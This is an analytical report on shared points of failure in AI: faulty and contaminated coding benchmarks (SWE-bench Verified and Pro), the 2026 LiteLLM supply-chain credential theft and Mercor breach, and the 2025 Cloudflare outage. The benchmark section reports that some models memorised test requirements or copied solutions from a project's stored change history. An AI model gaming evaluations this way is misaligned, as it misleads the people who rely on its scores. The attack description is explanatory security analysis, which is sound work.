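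Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) models firms that decide in turn whether to switch to a new standard and can't switch back. If they all prefer the new standard and know this about each other, they don't get stuck with the old one. With ten laboratories, the tenth will move if the other nine have, because 15 beats 4. The ninth can count on that, and so on back to the first, which can move because it knows the others will follow. Firms can still get stuck when they are unsure of each other's preferences, since each may be willing to follow but not to lead.

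Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes users who arrive one at a time, with different tastes, and choose once. Because each adoption makes a technology more attractive to later users, accidents in the order of arrival can decide which technology wins, even if it is the worse one. That could explain how a mediocre benchmark gets ahead, but it is less useful for explaining how laboratories stop using one, because they choose benchmarks again with every new model.

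Unlike the ten in the table, laboratories can also report both tests. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5, listing SWE-bench Verified beside the newer SWE-bench Pro. A laboratory that does so keeps the 13 it already has and pays only for the extra runs, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Once enough laboratories report both tests, a laboratory loses very little by dropping the old one.

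### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any objection. They judged 59.4 per cent of the 138 to have serious faults:

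- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the issue never mentioned. One problem from the code checker Pylint requires a function with the exact name "get_annotation". A correct patch that calls it anything else fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for extra work. One SymPy patch had repaired three separate issues. The problem describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
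- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. That is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier, after checking 40 of the hardest problems by hand.

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

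OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the human patch or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorized, or how much this raised their scores.

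Anthropic reached a milder conclusion about its own models. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. *Benchmark Contamination*, on the same site, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious patches. This is decent evidence that the improvement did not come from copying alone. But a screen for copied code could easily miss a model that writes its own patch and remembers only that the tests require something called "edit_only".

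The later scores are hard to explain without some help of that kind. If 82 problems are faulty, a model that solved all 418 sound ones and no others would score 83.6 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0 per cent, or 480 problems, which must include at least 62 that OpenAI's reviewers judged faulty. Perhaps the reviewers were too strict, or perhaps Opus 5 had memorised what the tests require. It may also be good at guessing a project's conventions, which is a useful skill but not the one the score is meant to measure.

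### One fault in many comparisons

If ten laboratories each publish a score on the same test, readers can compare 45 pairs of models, and every comparison depends on the same faulty problems. This is another common-cause failure, like the open internet connection at Irregular, but here it damages the measurements.

A problem that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount, so the scores understate what the models can do but the ranking stays the same. Faults that help some models more than others can distort the ranking. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 sound problems, but one has memorized many of the old patches and passes 62 of the 82 faulty problems, while the other passes 12. They score 87.6 and 77.6 per cent, although they program equally well. Averaging several attempts, as Anthropic does, reduces random variation but doesn't remove this ten-point gap.

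Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed patches that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. Every laboratory that relies on the automatic tests shares this error too.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had released in September 2025 with 1,865 harder problems from 41 projects. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored highest, at 23.3 per cent. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the designers expected less contamination because the public problems came from code under licences that restrict reuse, which they thought would keep it out of commercial training data.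 OpenAI's checks found milder contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

The new test spread quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, adopted it for a public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). All five models in R&D World's table have a score on it. The top score on its 731 public problems reached 80.3 per cent within eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the public problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and in parallel five engineers reviewed each one. The agents' review identified 200 broken problems (27.4 per cent of the 731) and the engineers' identified 249 (34.1 per cent). Neither group looked at the 445 problems the filter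 had passed, so the true figure could be higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, for a different reason. Some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history of changes. (Epoch AI deletes the later history before running SWE-bench Verified to prevent this.) The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. This substitution raised OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

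### Was anybody locked in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that people assert harmful lock-in far more often than they prove it. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguished choices that look poor only in hindsight from choices that people could have improved on at the time, given what they knew and for a net benefit, and only the second kind gives grounds for intervening.

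SWE-bench Verified mostly supports them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February, about 18 months after launching the benchmark and five months after SWE-bench Pro appeared. It did not need to wait for four others to stop first, and it had already been reporting SWE-bench Pro scores for some months.

Harmful lock-in also requires the new test to be better, and it is no longer clear that SWE-bench Pro is better than SWE-bench Verified. It could have seemed so in autumn 2025, but by OpenAI's later figures about 30 per cent of Pro's problems were broken, compared with at least 16 per cent of Verified's. The audits used different methods, so these figures are only roughly comparable, and Pro did have less contamination. But if Pro's quality in the ten-laboratory model were 2 instead of 5, every laboratory would have been better off staying with Verified, at 13, than moving together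 to Pro, at 12.

Laboratories showed some inertia in continuing to report SWE-bench Verified scores even though OpenAI had warned, in the 2024 post that launched the benchmark, that models had probably seen the problems in training. This may not have been lock-in, since the test could still separate good models from bad ones, despite its faults, while the best scores were climbing from 33 to 75 per cent. The benchmark has also not been completely abandoned. Anthropic's July system card still gives the 96.0 per cent score in the text, though not in the summary table, and Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, now labelled "Flawed".

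It also matters that OpenAI led the move. It had helped to create the benchmark, so other laboratories had reason to take its criticism seriously, and it named a replacement, which makes it easier for others to follow. But Farrell and Saloner's reassuring result assumes that everyone wants the same standard, and laboratories don't. The table below uses scores from Anthropic's card for its own Opus 5 and Fable 5 (then its most capable generally available model) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

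| Coding test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2 | 80 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 53.4 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| FrontierBench v0.1 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

OpenAI's model is about 15 points behind on the test that OpenAI disowned in July, and Anthropic put that test in the top row. Neither fact makes the audit wrong, and Artificial Analysis had its own reasons for leaving the test. Still, a laboratory's opinion of a benchmark depends partly on how its own models rank, so an outside body that runs every model is better placed to organise a change of benchmark. Artificial Analysis switched its whole index with one decision, which also shows how much can depend on a single publisher of rankings.

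OpenAI named no successor this time, and no single test has replaced SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* led with FrontierBench for coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that addresses several of the old faults. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks specifically for it, and its makers checked that the reference solution to each task earns full marks and the untouched code earns none. They have published 24 tasks and keep the other 76 secret to limit contamination. However, anyone can audit a public benchmark, as OpenAI showed twice, while a laboratory that wants a score on hidden tasks has to rely on whoever holds them.

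## A common gateway compromised: LiteLLM in March 2026

A compromised gateway can expose the credentials of everyone who uses it, whereas a faulty benchmark distorts scores. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a widely used free gateway, that stole credentials from the computers that ran them. One victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to several large AI developers.

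### One interface to many models

Model providers use different request formats, and each identifies customers by a secret code called an API key. An application that uses three providers directly needs code for three formats and has to store three keys. LiteLLM lets the application use a single format for all of them. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and AWS Bedrock among the providers LiteLLM can reach, and calls it one of the few options for brokering access to models at scale.

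LiteLLM comes as a library, which programmers build into an application, and as a proxy, a separate server that a whole company can share. An application sends the proxy a request with a key the proxy issued. The proxy checks which models the key's owner may use and whether any budget is left. It then picks a provider, translates the request, attaches the company's API key for that provider and sends it on. If that provider doesn't answer, the proxy can try another. Afterwards it records the cost and, if the company wants, the request and the answer.

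A gateway makes it much easier to change provider. Suppose a company has 20 applications, and each should be able to use any of three providers. The company would need 20 × 3 = 60 direct connections, but only 20 + 3 = 23 with a gateway. Replacing one provider means changing 20 connections without a gateway and one with it. The company may still have to rewrite some prompts, since models respond differently to the same words.

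But much of the difficulty of switching moves to the gateway. All 20 applications use keys that the gateway issued, and it stores the company's budgets, permissions and request history. This lock-in is limited because LiteLLM's code is open source, so a company can keep running its own copy whatever the developers do. Applications also usually send LiteLLM requests in OpenAI's format, which rival gateways accept too.

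The gateway also gathers secrets in one place. LiteLLM reported an incident, dated 18 March, in which a bug could, under certain settings, copy API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring records. Anyone with access to those records could have read the keys. No attacker was involved, and requests went through normally, so a customer would have had little reason to notice.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

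The attack six days later began at a different project, Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known security flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected Trivy's users to a malicious release on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically when preparing its own releases.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain why that was enough. Their release process did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it could pick up the malicious one. Every step of the process also ran in one shared environment that held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them even though it did not need them.

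The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control.

Anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM without pinning a version could have received the malicious code, including some people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the malicious versions. Programmers who used any of these packages depended indirectly on LiteLLM, and through it on Trivy.

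LiteLLM says the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the proxy, because the image pins its components to specific versions. So a company that ran the gateway from this image was safer than a programmer who installed the library that morning to try it out.

The dependencies of a customer with three model providers look like this, with each arrow pointing to something that the customer or the gateway relies on:

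```
      Customer's applications
                 |
                 v
         LiteLLM (gateway) -------> Trivy (scans LiteLLM's releases)
          /      |      \
         v       v       v
  Provider A  Provider B  Provider C
```

A customer that reaches three providers through LiteLLM still has two if one provider fails, but loses all three if LiteLLM fails. LiteLLM reported that a defective release caused a production outage in September 2026. Trivy is a less obvious weakness because no customer's request passes through it, so a customer who listed only the services its applications contact would have missed it. It was a single point of failure for security but not for availability, since the applications would have kept running if Trivy had simply stopped working.

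Adding a fourth provider would not have helped. A second gateway would have helped only if its makers had not exposed their release credentials to Trivy in the same way. The diagram also leaves out the direct link that many real customers had to Trivy, which they used to scan their own software.

### How long, and how many

Sources disagree about the date of the malicious releases. LiteLLM gives 24 March at 10:39 UTC. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, as does a lawsuit it describes, but that can't be right because Willison was writing about the attack on 25 March.

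Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes passed before PyPI quarantined them, and Hnyk used 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and the security firm Sonatype, in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026), says at least two hours. PyPI reports that the first user complaint came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have ended. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably the better one. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for exposure.

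Some estimates of the damage are download counts, while others are based on files that the attackers stole. The security firms Hudson Rock and CloudSEK analysed these files in August. *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) presents Hudson Rock's analysis, and The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's.

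| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in 46 minutes | 46,996 | Willison, from Hnyk |
| Downloads over the whole exposure | over 119,000 | PyPI |
| Files in the stolen archive | 433,909 | Hudson Rock |
| Records of automated software jobs that the firm could link to an organisation | 118,829 | Hudson Rock |
| Organisations in those records | 2,488 | Hudson Rock |
| Organisations potentially exposed | over 2,500 | The Hacker News, from CloudSEK |

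The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Hnyk's works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. Neither count shows how many victims there were, because companies build and test software on automated systems that may download a package again for every job. One busy company can account for hundreds of downloads.

Early reports, including a SecurityWeek headline on 12 August, blamed LiteLLM for all 2,500 affected organisations. On 14 August, SecurityWeek reported that over 95 per cent of them had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. Trivy was responsible for those exposures. That leaves fewer than 125 organisations. More may have installed the malicious LiteLLM versions, since a company could have been exposed through both Trivy and LiteLLM, but LiteLLM was clearly a small part of a larger campaign.

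Some accounts do not reflect the correction. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) still attributes all 2,488 organisations to a single 40-minute window at PyPI. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, misreports the 434,000 files as 434,000 affected software pipelines.

Even the corrected number measures exposure rather than confirmed harm, and CloudSEK told The Hacker News that its totals are not a victim count. The archive may also leave some victims out. GitGuardian notes that many of the stolen records contain working passwords but no company name, email address or other clue to whose they are, so nobody can warn the owners. Removing the packages didn't help anyone whose secrets had already been stolen, because a copied credential works until somebody replaces it, as the security firm SOCRadar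 points out.

Far fewer breaches have been confirmed. Hudson Rock has matched records in the archive to companies that later suffered ransomware attacks, but these matches show only that the attackers could have used those records. Mercor is the clearest public case of a company tracing its breach to LiteLLM.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM and that outside investigators were at work.

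Most of the detail about the stolen data comes from the hackers or court filings. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes. The Next Web breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft. Lapsus$ published samples, which makes its claim more credible, but Nolan could not establish how the group had obtained the data. Security researchers believe Lapsus$ works with TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack.

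The more worrying possibility for the AI developers was that the breach had revealed how they train their models. Mercor's work for a developer can involve the rules for selecting examples, the instructions for labelling them and the developer's wider training plans. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed such material. A competitor could learn more from it than from a finished dataset, and Mercor was working for several competing developers at once.

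Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI opened an investigation but continued its projects. The difference could reflect what each had entrusted to Mercor or how easily each could get the same work done elsewhere. Neither company has said which.

The LiteLLM compromise may also have helped a small group of people gain unauthorised access in April to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the group guessed the model's online location from the names of earlier Anthropic models, which it had learned about from the Mercor breach. The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention.

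The same article says that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had special access to Anthropic's services. That access seems to have mattered at least as much as the naming pattern, which a determined person might have worked out without Mercor's data. The article's conclusion that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor" goes further than its evidence. The reporting suggests only that information from Mercor helped somebody misuse access they already had.

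Tom's Hardware also says that LiteLLM's breach allegedly resulted from fake security credentials supplied by a company called Delve. This does not fit LiteLLM's account. A worthless certificate might help explain why nobody caught the weak release process, but the attackers got in through Trivy.

### Are popular programs safer or more dangerous?

In 2003 Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They compared that dominance to a monoculture, a region planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on most. They argued that Microsoft's hold over its users kept the monoculture in place, and that governments should insist on more variety in the systems that society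 depends on.

The argument also explains which targets attackers choose. If an attack costs c to prepare and yields a value v from each of n machines, the attacker gains nv − c. Preparation costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million, so popular programs are more attractive. If preparation costs $50,000 and each machine is worth $1 on average, the attacker must compromise more than 50,000 machines to profit. A gateway raises the value per machine because it stores keys to other services. At $10 a machine, the attacker needs only 5,000 to break even.

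PyPI puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week, and The Next Web cites an estimate that it is present in 36 per cent of cloud environments. But it is unclear whether the attackers singled it out. They also used a token stolen through Trivy to publish malicious versions of telnyx, a much less popular package, so they may have used whatever publishing credentials they had stolen. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* describes such credentials as the clearest route for spreading beyond Trivy. Trivy fits the monoculture argument better, because that one tool gave the attackers a way into thousands of organisations.

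The usual reply is that widely used open-source software has more people to inspect and repair it, or, as Eric Raymond put it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The LiteLLM attack offers some support for this. A programmer named McMahon traced a crash on his computer to the new package and published his findings, and word spread through programmers' forums within the hour. His FutureSearch post, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), says FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI, which received 13 reports in all.

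PyPI's figures for the two packages allow a rough comparison:

| Package | Upload to first report | Upload to quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |

The more popular package was available for about a third less time. For popularity to do no extra harm, the time would have to fall in proportion to the number of users, so a package with ten times as many users would have to be removed ten times as fast. The reduction of a third falls well short of proportional, though two cases are too few to measure the relationship between popularity and removal time.

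Luck also played a part in the discovery. McMahon's computer crashed because of a mistake in the malicious code, which kept starting new copies of itself until the memory ran out. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written code would still have been stealing secrets unnoticed. That may be too pessimistic. Sonatype says its automatic tools blocked the packages within seconds, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

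Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers had changed only the packages on PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) warns about this kind of mismatch between published source code and installed software. LiteLLM responded by separating the stages of its release process, replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones and signing its releases so that users could check where they came from.

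In a second attack, on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, so checking the signature would not have protected anyone. GitGuardian explains that a developer had accidentally published an administrative key in May. The team deleted the file about three hours later but did not cancel the key, which still worked more than four months afterwards and led the attackers to an owner's account. PyPI quarantined the release in under two hours. This time the attack also reached container images, which had been the safer option in March, and the code searched the proxy's database, where the providers' keys are stored. GitGuardian found no source linking the two attacks.

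Waiting to install new releases might protect users better than inspecting them. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any package published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, because PyPI quarantined each within four hours. However, cooldowns rely partly on other people installing early and noticing problems, and they can delay urgent fixes. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes a later flaw in the proxy that attackers used before a three-day cooldown would have ended. PyPI therefore advises users to let security fixes through sooner.

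Openness also has a drawback here, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for its most serious flaws privately before publishing them. This gives some organisations time to upgrade, but everyone else has to wait for a fix that already exists.

### Which suppliers are easy to drop

A few months before the LiteLLM attack, OpenAI's customers were exposed through one of its suppliers, which they had not chosen themselves. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used to study activity on the website for its API (the interface through which other software reaches its models). The attacker had exported customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. According to OpenAI, the data included no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details.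 The main danger was that criminals could use the data to write convincing fake messages to OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, notified the affected customers and promised wider security reviews of its suppliers. It could drop Mixpanel quickly because no request to a model depended on it. Switching off a gateway can be more disruptive than losing an analytics tool's information about visitors, because it may cut a company's applications off from every model they use.

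LiteLLM's users do not seem to have left in large numbers. NetSPI put its downloads at 95 million in the month before the March attack, and pepy.tech's *litellm* counted about 97 million in the 30 days to mid-November, most of which fell after the October attack. These totals are weak evidence that users stayed, because they include automated downloads and new users can hide the departure of old ones. Some companies may have judged the repairs good enough, and others may have found leaving too much work. Many may have made no decision at all, because another package kept installing LiteLLM for them.

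## Deciding which requests get through: the Cloudflare outage and shared identity checks

LiteLLM's users installed their own gateway, though some did so unknowingly. People who use ChatGPT or Claude in a browser also go through an intermediary, but the AI company chooses it for them. On 18 November 2025, that intermediary was Cloudflare, and a fault unrelated to the models caused it to return error pages for many requests over several hours.

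Cloudflare runs data centres in more than 300 places. A website that uses it publishes Cloudflare's internet addresses in place of its own, so each request reaches Cloudflare first. Cloudflare screens out attacks, answers from a stored copy if it has one, and forwards the rest. A stored copy can supply a logo, but a new question to a chatbot has to reach the model. About 20 per cent of websites use the service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

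### How a permission change stopped the traffic

Cloudflare's Bot Management product estimates whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. A machine-learning model gives the request a bot score, and the website's owner decides how to handle requests with low scores. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits of a request it uses to calculate the score. Because bots' tactics change quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

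Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to that file. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces it. They wanted each query to run under the account of whoever made it, instead of a shared system account, so that one person's bad query would not affect everyone else's. As a side effect, the accounts could now see descriptions of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The query that built the feature file asked for every column of a table with a certain name but did not specify the database, so it began to return the same columns more than once.

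The file went to Cloudflare's proxies, the servers that receive requests on a website's behalf. The proxies set aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so they normally used. The faulty file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled, which would make only about 120, so it must have grown by more than that or started out larger.) The file failed to load, and the code on the newer proxies crashed because it did not handle that failure.

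The engineers were updating the database gradually, so a file built on an updated part was bad and a file built elsewhere was good. Every five minutes the network could receive either kind, so it repeatedly failed and recovered. This made Cloudflare's staff suspect an attack, especially since their public status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. Eventually every part of the database produced the bad file, and the failure became constant.

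Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time of the first errors. At 13:05 engineers moved two of the affected products to an older version of the proxy, which helped. They stopped making new feature files at 14:24, sent out an old one that worked, and restarted the proxies. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was normal by 17:06.

Cloudflare made the database change in stages, but the faulty file it produced went everywhere within minutes. Distributing the file more slowly would give new bots more time to evade detection. A safeguard with a smaller drawback would be for each proxy to reject a file it can't load and keep the previous one, leaving bot detection slightly out of date. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches for turning a feature off across the whole network.

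### Errors from one proxy, zeros from the other

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy, FL, to a newer one, FL2. Both received the bad file. FL2 returned server errors, so requests never reached the website. FL kept running but could not calculate bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero, which is at the bot end of the scale.

| Customer's setup | Newer proxy (FL2) | Older proxy (FL) |
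|---|---|---|
| Blocks requests with low bot scores | Error pages | Many real people blocked as bots |
| Has Bot Management but no rules that use the score | Error pages | No effect |

The older proxy did less damage overall, but its failure was probably harder to spot. An error page is an obvious failure, but a website owner who saw a surge of blocked bots might have thought the protection was working well.

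Cloudflare's account does not name ChatGPT or Claude or say which proxy handled their traffic. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected companies. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports timeouts and server errors, concentrated among services that used Bot Management, while the network paths to Cloudflare looked clear. Server errors are consistent with the newer proxy, but ThousandEyes did not break them down by company.

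### Getting around Cloudflare

A website can temporarily bypass Cloudflare by changing its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, so that visitors go straight to its own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare published a notice about the problem. The social network X began to fail at around 12:00, switched away from Cloudflare at around 13:40 and returned the next day.

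X worked again after the switch, but more slowly for distant users. Connection delays rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds in Tokyo, from 2.4 to 114 in Dublin, and from 4.1 to 8.3 in Seattle. An extra tenth of a second would hardly matter to somebody waiting for a chatbot to write a paragraph. The loss of protection matters more, because X's servers were now exposed to the internet without Cloudflare's filters.

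Many websites could not switch away from Cloudflare during the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that some could not reach the Cloudflare portal where they would have made the change, and that others also got their DNS from Cloudflare. The portal's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed to load. These customers may have been able to switch easily on an ordinary day, but during the outage they needed Cloudflare's own services to do it.

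### What a backup is worth

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.9 per cent availability is down for 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. A customer whose traffic failed from 11:28 to 14:30 on 18 November 2025 lost about three hours, so it could still have met a 99.9 per cent target for the year.

Services that a request needs one after another add to each other's downtime. Suppose a chatbot needs an outer filter, a login service and a model, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. All three work for

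0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997,

or 99.7 per cent of the time, which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year.

Alternatives, by contrast, increase availability. If a company can use either of two chatbots, each with 99.9 per cent availability, and they fail independently, both will be down at once for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. That is about 32 seconds a year.

The 32 seconds assume that the two chatbots share nothing. If both sit behind the same outer filter, the company loses both whenever the filter fails, and the filter soon accounts for nearly all the downtime:

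| Availability of the shared filter | Yearly downtime with two chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 32 seconds |
| 99.999% | about 6 minutes |
| 99.99% | about 53 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |

In the last row, the company pays for two chatbots behind a shared filter and gets roughly the availability of a single chatbot with no filter. Adding a third chatbot behind the same filter would reduce downtime by less than 32 seconds a year. On 18 November, a user who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both, and would have had little reason to know beforehand that they shared a supplier.

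Switching also takes time. ThousandEyes noticed that most companies waited to switch until Cloudflare had confirmed the fault, about half an hour after it began. If a main service fails four times a year and the user needs 30 minutes each time to notice and switch, the delays add up to two hours of downtime a year, no matter how independent the backup is.

ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had trouble at the same time again on 3 September 2026, according to RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was also having outages, and people speculated about a link. Without an explanation from the companies, a shared cause is only a possibility. Three independent services with 99 per cent availability would all be down together for about 32 seconds a year, so a morning of overlapping trouble suggests some connection. But the companies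 were reporting raised error rates, which are much more common than full outages, and when one chatbot failed, its users might have flooded the others.

### Who pays for a backup

A company pays the whole cost of its backup but bears only part of the harm from its outages. Suppose failures of a chatbot company's outer filter cost the company $60,000 a year in lost sales and its users $90,000 a year in wasted work. A second filter would prevent both losses but cost the company $100,000 a year. The company would be $40,000 worse off with the second filter, so it doesn't buy one, even though the company and its users together would be $50,000 better off.

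The company would buy the backup filter to avoid its own losses if the price were $50,000, and at $200,000 the filter wouldn't be worth buying even after counting everyone's losses. The company therefore buys too little backup only when the price is between its own loss and everyone's total loss. A contract that made it compensate users in full would fix this, but a refund of a day's subscription covers much less than a lost day of work.

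Competition can narrow the gap, since a chatbot that still works when its rivals are down may win some of their users. But it can widen the gap too, because users may be more forgiving of an outage that also hits many other services. That would give each company a reason to pick the most popular supplier. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI services.

Martin Greenfield, who runs the consultancy Quod Orbis, told Krebs on Security that companies should use more than one DNS supplier and spread out their filtering. The advice is sensible for a large AI developer, but a small company would have to maintain two sets of security rules and might not notice a mistake in the rarely used set until it needed those rules.

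### Fail open or fail closed

Sites that switched away from Cloudflare were in effect manually failing open, because requests got through without the usual checks. Aaron Turner of the security research firm IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. He warned that attackers could see the change in DNS and would try to attack sites that Cloudflare had been protecting.

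Whether to fail open depends on how much harm a bad request can do. Suppose that a fraction *b* of requests are harmful, that serving a legitimate request is worth *V*, and that serving a harmful one costs *H*. Letting everything through is better than blocking everything if

(1 − *b*) × *V* > *b* × *H*.

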